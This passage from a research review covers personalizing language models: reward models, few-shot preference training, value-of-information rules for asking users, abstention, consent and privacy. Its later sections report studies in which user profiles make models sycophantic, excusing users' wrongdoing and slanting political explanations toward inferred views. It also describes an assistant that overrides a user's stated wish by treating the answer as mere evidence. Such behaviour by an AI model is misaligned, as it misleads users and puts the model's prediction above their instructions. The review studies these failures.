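*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the same structure but required the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It reported 71.0% accuracy for new users among PRISM's real participants, compared with 61.0% for a pooled reward model, even though it had fewer than four comparisons per new user on average. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons per new user, its lead was about 2 to 6 points.

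Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce accuracies as high as these. They report that LoRe's developers told them in private correspondence that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published figures. The reported lead over pooled training is therefore not reliable evidence.

Eldagla and colleagues then asked how much the personal part contributes. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a deviation:

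$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

A user's reward weights can be split into weights shared by all users and that user's deviation from them, just as a person's response to an item can be split into the item's mean and the person's deviation from it. Training penalizes large deviations, and the strength of the penalty determines how much evidence it takes to move a user away from the shared weights. With a very large penalty, everyone has the same reward. The weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes.

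The researchers tested this on PRISM and on 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, a data set with participants in five countries. These 200 users had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Skywork, a reward model from 2024, predicted 64% of their held-out choices, LoRe predicted 61%, and the new method predicted 67%. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed the new method's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared weights.

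The person-swap test gave the same result. On both data sets, a reward fitted to the user did no better than one fitted to another user chosen at random. Removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, adding personal weights to the shared ones lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

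LoRe fitted 99.5% of the choices used in training but correctly predicted only 61% of new ones, because it gave too much weight to personal evidence and memorized choices that partly reflected noise.

A failure to find personal preferences could also mean that the method can't detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known preferences that often conflicted. For these users, the user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong personal preferences with as much data as PRISM contains, but it might miss weak ones or ones its features don't represent.

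The pooled model gets a third of choices wrong. Some of those errors may also be noise, but estimating how many requires a test-retest ceiling.

A few weights per user may not capture how people differ very well. Most of the stable variation in survey answers was specific to particular questions. Eldagla and colleagues used up to 20 features, and 20 weights can't store many exceptions to a person's general tastes. More data may not solve this, and developers are trying to use less. In one test in *PerSPL* (2026), which builds on LoRe's architecture, each new user provides only 12 labelled comparisons.

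### Training a model to use examples

Few-shot preference optimization, or FSPO, keeps the user's comparisons in the prompt but trains the model to make better use of them. In Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, each training example combines several choices by one user with another choice by the same user that the model has to predict. The training minimizes the average error over many users:

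$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\,\mathcal{L}_\theta\left(\text{held-out choice of } u \mid \text{earlier choices of } u\right)\right]$$

The loss compares the new model π with the original one, π₀:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here *y*ᵥᵥ is the response the user preferred and *y*ₗ the one they rejected, and all the probabilities depend on the user's earlier choices. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one until the gap reaches 1/(2β). This loss, known as IPO, can also be used without earlier choices in the prompt, which is ordinary pooled training.

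FSPO addresses the problem of unused information by learning from thousands of users how some choices predict others. This should help it give each choice a better weight. It needs few comparisons from each new user but a great many for training. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million comparisons with language models and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B (2024). The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's in a test with 1,500 simulated users.

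| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% |
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training achieved about two thirds of FSPO's gain over the original model. It also beat VPL and the original model with the user's choices in its prompt, even though it used no personal data in training or in generating responses. Much of a personalized method's advantage over an untrained model may therefore come from training rather than personalization.

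This affects how to read the study's test with 50 real people, who answered 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68% of the time and to those of a model fine-tuned on example answers 72% of the time, but they did not compare FSPO's responses with pooled IPO's. Their preference could therefore come from personalization, generally better responses or both. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains the same reward model with and without a summary of the user, a design that would help separate these explanations here.

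The simulated users were also unusually easy to predict. Singh and colleagues started with descriptions based on age, gender and location. When a description didn't determine a choice, they had a language model choose at random and add a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. They also removed choices that changed when the two responses swapped places. The rewriting reduced the average entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split. Real people repeat their choices much less reliably. The simulated users may also be stereotypes, because they start from demographic traits and a language model fills in their preferences. A model trained on them could learn to apply those stereotypes to real users, though Singh and colleagues didn't test for this.

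### Correcting the predictions of a frozen model

A developer who can't retrain a model can correct its output instead. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a small network *g* to predict a person's survey answer from the question, the person's profile and the answers that eight different language models gave when playing that person:

$$\hat{z}_{pi} = g\left(\text{question}_i,\ \text{profile}_p,\ y_1, \dots, y_8\right)$$

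They kept all eight answers instead of averaging them because disagreement between the models can be informative. A question that splits the models between 1 and 7 probably differs from one they all answer with a 4. The table gives individual-level accuracy on *Twin-2K-500* and on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected.

| Input to the prediction | *Twin-2K-500* | Pew questions |
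|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer, uncorrected | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Question and profile, no model answers | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| The same, plus one GPT-4o answer | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus the average of eight models' answers | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| The same, plus all eight answers | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement over GPT-4o already appears in the second row, which uses no model answers. The clearest case is a third data set, on school mathematics, where Jiang and Liu report that correction reduced the error by 71%, compared with 70% without any language model's answers.

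The likely reason is that the correction learned the average answer to each question. Jiang and Liu trained it on 80% of the person-question pairs and tested it on the rest, so it had usually seen other people's answers to the same question. They don't compare it with predicting that average or test it with people's profiles swapped, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence of how well it identifies individuals.

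Correction looks more useful for predicting the average answer to questions nobody has answered yet, which Jiang and Liu tested separately. For *Twin-2K-500*, accuracy was 86.3% when they averaged 50 uncorrected GPT-4o answers, 87.4% with a correction based only on the question and 93.3% with a correction that also used the 50 answers. Each test set had about 20 questions, so the figures are rough, but the Pew questions showed the same pattern. This correction directly addresses the systematic lean in models' answers. An assistant could combine a corrected average with properly weighted evidence about its user, though Jiang and Liu did not test that combination.

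### The user or the topic?

Person-swap tests, which replace a user's history with a stranger's, can exaggerate the value of personal data. The stranger's history usually covers different topics, so accuracy may drop only because the new history is off-topic.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this by having a model sort news articles into 15 categories, a task that doesn't involve opinions. The model, Qwen2.5-3B (2024), received six of the user's earlier articles. They kept it frozen and trained a smaller network to compress the history for it.

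| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and similarity | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained to work without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with the history removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The usual person-swap test compares the first row with the last, which differ by 10 points. But the user's own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained without history, and by about 1 point over articles by other people on the same subjects. For users who weren't in the training data, its advantage over a similar user's history was 0.65 points, and the true difference could easily be zero.

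Two of the person-swap tests described earlier avoid this problem, because *HugAgent* kept to interviews on the same topic and Ahn and colleagues left the prompts unchanged. *PRIME* (2025) is harder to interpret. Using data from ChangeMyView, it replaced both a user's written profile and the weights trained on that user's posts with those of another user. Every measure of accuracy fell, even when the replacement came from the most similar user. This is some evidence that the profile and weights captured personal information, but *PRIME* selected questions that were hard to answer without the user's history.

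### From preferred responses to predicted stances

Few of the studies on how models mispredict people tested an assistant. The personalization studies mostly tested whether a reward model predicts a user's choice between two responses, or whether users like the personalized responses. Applying the error studies to personalization is therefore an inference, stronger for some methods than others. An assistant that reads a profile in its prompt does much the same thing as a digital twin and will probably make similar mistakes. A reward model fitted to a user's own choices works differently and could be free of stereotyping even if it is built on the same language model.

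Liking a response is also different from agreeing with it. Somebody may prefer short, informal responses on every subject, and a model can learn this without learning anything about their views on taxes. The tests with real volunteers can't show whether a model learned more than style, because Singh and colleagues left out questions about values and asked for things like travel recommendations. They did so partly because personalization on political subjects could reinforce users' existing biases.

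If users prefer responses that match their views, a personalized reward model may learn their stances indirectly, but it will then reward the assistant for agreeing with them. The model might correctly predict a user's stance on a proposal and still be bad at predicting whether that stance would shift, because an assistant that only gives arguments for one side produces no evidence of how the user would respond to arguments for the other.

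## Asking the user instead of guessing

The best evidence of a user's stance on a question is usually the user's own answer to it. Ahn and colleagues found that most of what is stable in people's answers is specific to the question. In their data, predicting a person's answer from the average answer to that question gives a typical error of 26 points. Using one earlier answer from the person to the same question lowers that error to about 21 points. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions, which draw on hundreds of the person's other answers, could lower it only to about 25, even with ideal rescaling.

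Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could learn people's preferences by asking them, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, it asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants instead wrote a description of their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases.

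In most comparisons, GPT-4's questions improved the predictions more than people's own descriptions did. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three domains, although the difference on moral judgements could be due to chance. The 388 participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. Some descriptions were also wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

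Well-chosen questions about other subjects can also replace much of a long profile. *VISTA* (2026) presents a method for choosing such questions and tests it on 848 respondents to the World Values Survey. Asking one of 131 possible questions produced 43.5% of the improvement that came from using a respondent's full history, and asking two produced 70.1%. But the full improvement may be small, and on a second data set the method had no clear advantage over an existing method.

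### Limits of asking

Answering questions takes time and attention, and some people mind it more than others. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports a small study in which responses to a system's questions varied more between users than between tasks.

Users' answers are also imperfect evidence. People often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, and some have no stance until asked. *Vision* (2026) suggests that a future assistant might recognize when a user has no single stable preference, in which case more questions wouldn't help.

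The value of an answer also depends on how often the assistant can use it. If a user says they prefer brief replies, the assistant can apply that to hundreds of later conversations. A choice of school or surgeon may come up only once, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer helps enough with that one choice. The answer may also be less reliable, because the user has no experience of similar choices. But such choices can matter so much that asking is still worthwhile.

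### Calculating whether to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, combine these considerations using a rule from decision theory. The system keeps a probability *b*(θ) for each thing θ that the user might want. If *U*(θ, *a*) is the value of action *a* to a user who wants θ, then the value of acting now is the average value of the best available action:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

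For each possible question *q*, the system considers every answer *y* the user might give. It works out how that answer would change its probabilities, from *b* to *b*ᵧ, and how well it could then act. The value of the question is the average improvement:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

If the best question is worth more than it costs the user, the system asks it. Otherwise, the system acts.

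Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter to the council about a planned bus lane but doesn't say whether they support it. From earlier conversations, the assistant estimates an 80% chance that they do. A letter on the right side scores 10, a letter on the wrong side scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. Writing in support without asking scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. A fully reliable answer would raise the letter's score to 10. That gain of 2 is more than the 1 point lost by asking, so the assistant should ask.

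Now suppose the user's answer matches what they want only 85% of the time, whichever side they are on. A letter that follows the answer is worth 8.5 on average, so the question is worth only 0.5. The table adds two cases. In the last, the assistant also sends the letter, and a letter on the wrong side embarrasses the user.

| Case | Chance of support | Reliability of the answer | Value of a wrong letter | Value of asking | Best choice |
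|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answer | 80% | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Less reliable answer | 80% | 85% | 0 | 0.5 | Write |
| Assistant surer of the user | 95% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | Write |
| Assistant sends the letter | 80% | 85% | −30 | 2.0 | Ask |

The calculation depends on the assistant's probability estimates. If it puts the chance of support at 95% when the real figure for similar users is 80%, it will write without asking, even though a reliable answer would be worth 2. A stereotype can therefore make the assistant guess wrong and also make it too confident to ask.

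Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) estimate the probabilities and imagine the possible answers. They used four tasks, including flight recommendations and online shopping, and varied the penalty for asking a question. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

Users can also correct a mistake without being asked a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility when calculating whether to ask. Suppose the right letter is worth 10 points and the assistant's first draft has an 80% chance of being right. If correcting a wrong draft subtracts 3 points and always leads to the right letter, writing first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. If asking subtracts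 1 point and gets a reliable answer, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant should therefore write first, as long as it doesn't send the letter.

In one test, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A method that put examples of other users in the prompt satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Giving reasoning models more reasoning effort didn't have the same benefit, because they then tended to ask fewer questions.

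### Choosing the question

Other people's preferences can help a system choose what to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For each new user, CAPE asks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the whole profile, updates its probabilities, and then chooses the next question.

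With five questions per user, CAPE's responses scored 80.8% for alignment with simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask through reinforcement learning. CAPE's model of users has about 12,000 parameters, while the other system has 8 billion. Information about how preferences are related seems to have mattered more than model size.

Both studies used simulated users whose preferences were about style or household tasks. In the GATE study, GPT-4 could stand in for people fairly well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. The gains may therefore be smaller when an assistant asks real people about contested issues.

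### Models that act anyway

By default, models ask users too few questions. In *PrefDisco* (2025), models could ask up to five questions but asked only 1.42 on average. In 29.0% of cases, their attempt to personalize a response matched the user's preferences worse than a generic response did.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the replies people want with those that models write. Annotators read 500 dialogues and chose between possible replies. When the user had clearly stated a preference, the annotators chose a reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When later remarks had made the preference uncertain, they chose such a reply only 8.5% of the time. In 82% of these cases, they preferred a reply that asked for information, checked the old preference or offered several options.

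Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both 2026), still mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of the uncertain cases. They picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, but wrote a suitable reply themselves only 37% of the time. When the researchers told them which approach to take, the models followed it in 95% of turns, so they are able to ask but don't do it often enough unprompted.

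However, the annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they didn't have to answer the questions themselves. This may have made asking seem less burdensome than it is.

### Declining to predict

An assistant can also abstain, which means making no prediction about the user. If a right prediction gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and abstaining is worth 0, then predicting is worthwhile only if

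$$P(\text{right}) > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

When the assistant sends the bus-lane letter itself, *g* is 10 and *l* is 30, so the threshold is 75%. At 80%, sending the letter without an answer is just worthwhile, but at 70% sending nothing is better. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends testing models across a range of thresholds to show how harmful errors must be before a model is no longer worth consulting.

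*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes digital twins that answered survey questions on behalf of crowd workers only when the model gave its chosen rating a probability above 75%. The twins left the other 48.9% of questions to the workers. Their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a 7-point scale, an individual-level accuracy of about 84%. But a model may be confident mainly about questions that nearly everyone answers alike, where predicting each question's average answer would also work well.

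To decide when to ask, a model also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Post-training can make a model far too certain of one answer, as it did with the OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues tested. Developers should check calibration separately for people with unusual views, since in an overall average, overconfidence about them can cancel out underconfidence about everyone else.

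### When a profile makes an assistant more agreeable

Over-adaptation is the opposite error to ignoring the user. The assistant infers the user's group or opinion, then tells them what it predicts they want to hear. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement, is one form of this.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then tested five models from 2025 on ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models replied with no information about the student, with the student's conversations, or with a summary of those conversations, called a memory profile. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

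| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations, points | Change with memory profile, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of their effect. Unrelated conversations also made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more agreeable and Gemini 9 points more agreeable. The results for GPT-5.1 suggest that the problem isn't inevitable.

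*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 14 models and 3,298 messages tailored to synthetic personas. Agreement counted as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing the matching persona's profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and by as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o mini (2024).

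Another persona's profile had little effect. But each message was tailored to its persona, so the matching profile was probably also the most relevant to the topic, as in the person-swap tests that Romanova and colleagues criticized.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the details of a user's profile often have little effect on whether a reply is sycophantic. Of the queries that led to sycophantic replies, 57.8% led to them with at least three quarters of the personas, and 5.5% with a quarter or fewer. An assistant can therefore become more agreeable because it has a profile, without using anything distinctive about the user.

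Training on users' choices could also make a model more likely to agree with them, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in pooled preference data. In one data set, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Some users could still consistently reward flattery without it showing in these averages.

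Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. GPT-4.1 mini inferred those views somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When a model inferred the views accurately, students rated its explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views, on a 4-point scale, than when it could not infer them. Predicting a user's views more accurately can therefore make this form of sycophancy worse.

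### Stances, wishes and interests

Suppose a user whose messages suggest they oppose nuclear power asks for the best arguments on both sides. Their predicted stance is opposition, their stated wish is a balanced account, and their considered interest is what they would want after learning the relevant facts and having time to think.

If the assistant plays down the arguments for nuclear power because it expects the user to dislike them, it replaces what the user wants with its own prediction. If it argues for the view it thinks the user would reach on reflection, it relies on an even weaker prediction. In the tests on deliberative polls, models often mispredicted even the average change in people's views after they received balanced information.

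The ask-or-act calculation can also lead the assistant to override a stated wish, because it counts the user's answer as evidence rather than as an instruction. Suppose the assistant was 90% sure that the user supported the bus lane and considers answers 85% reliable. If the user then says they oppose the lane, the assistant still puts the chance of support at 61% and writes in favour, which few users would accept. Once the user has answered, the assistant should follow the answer or explain its doubts.

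An assistant can follow a user's stated wish without agreeing with everything the user believes. For example, it can write the letter the user asked for and still point out a factual error in the user's argument.

### Prediction and consent

One argument for better models of individuals is that asking isn't always possible. *Aplaud* (2026) notes that survey participants drop out, tire of questions and expect higher payments. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) argues that better digital twins could make surveys cheaper and help researchers test questions before using them. An assistant also makes hundreds of small choices that nobody would want to discuss. If it can't predict what the individual wants, it will often choose what would suit the average user.

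Some argue that even a correct prediction should not replace consent or participation. Someone who would almost certainly agree to share their medical records still hasn't given permission. People who take part in a decision can also reject the options, propose others or change their minds, which they can't do when a model only predicts their answer to a fixed question. SYN-DIGITS itself warns that people could pass off simulated answers as real public opinion.

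Prediction is easiest to justify when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, such as in the length of a reply or the first draft of a letter. It is hardest to justify when an action needs the person's authorization, as with a vote, a medical procedure or a message sent in their name, because even an accurate prediction doesn't give that authorization. For everyday use, *Vision* proposes that assistants explain their assumptions and let users respond with corrections such as "only when I am alone" or "do not use this information".

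### The privacy cost of knowing the user

Richer profiles also put more personal information at risk. Much of the data in the German panel study was about people's jobs, households and migration, which not everyone would want to give an assistant. Models can infer things that users never state, as Jain and colleagues' results on political views show. Their participants could delete messages from the study, but only six did, removing 14 messages in total. Deleting a message doesn't prevent a model from inferring the same information from the remaining messages.

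Asking questions also poses a privacy risk. The GATE researchers warn that a small amount of information about a person can sometimes predict many other characteristics. A system like CAPE favors questions that elicit such information, because it chooses the one that reveals most about the whole profile. A system that chooses questions for their value to the current task is less likely to do this, and it can discard the answer once the task is finished.

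SYN-DIGITS lists asking people fewer sensitive questions as a benefit of digital twins. But if a twin correctly predicts an answer the person would have refused to give, it reveals that information without their consent. When an assistant asks directly, the user at least knows what it is trying to learn and can refuse to answer.
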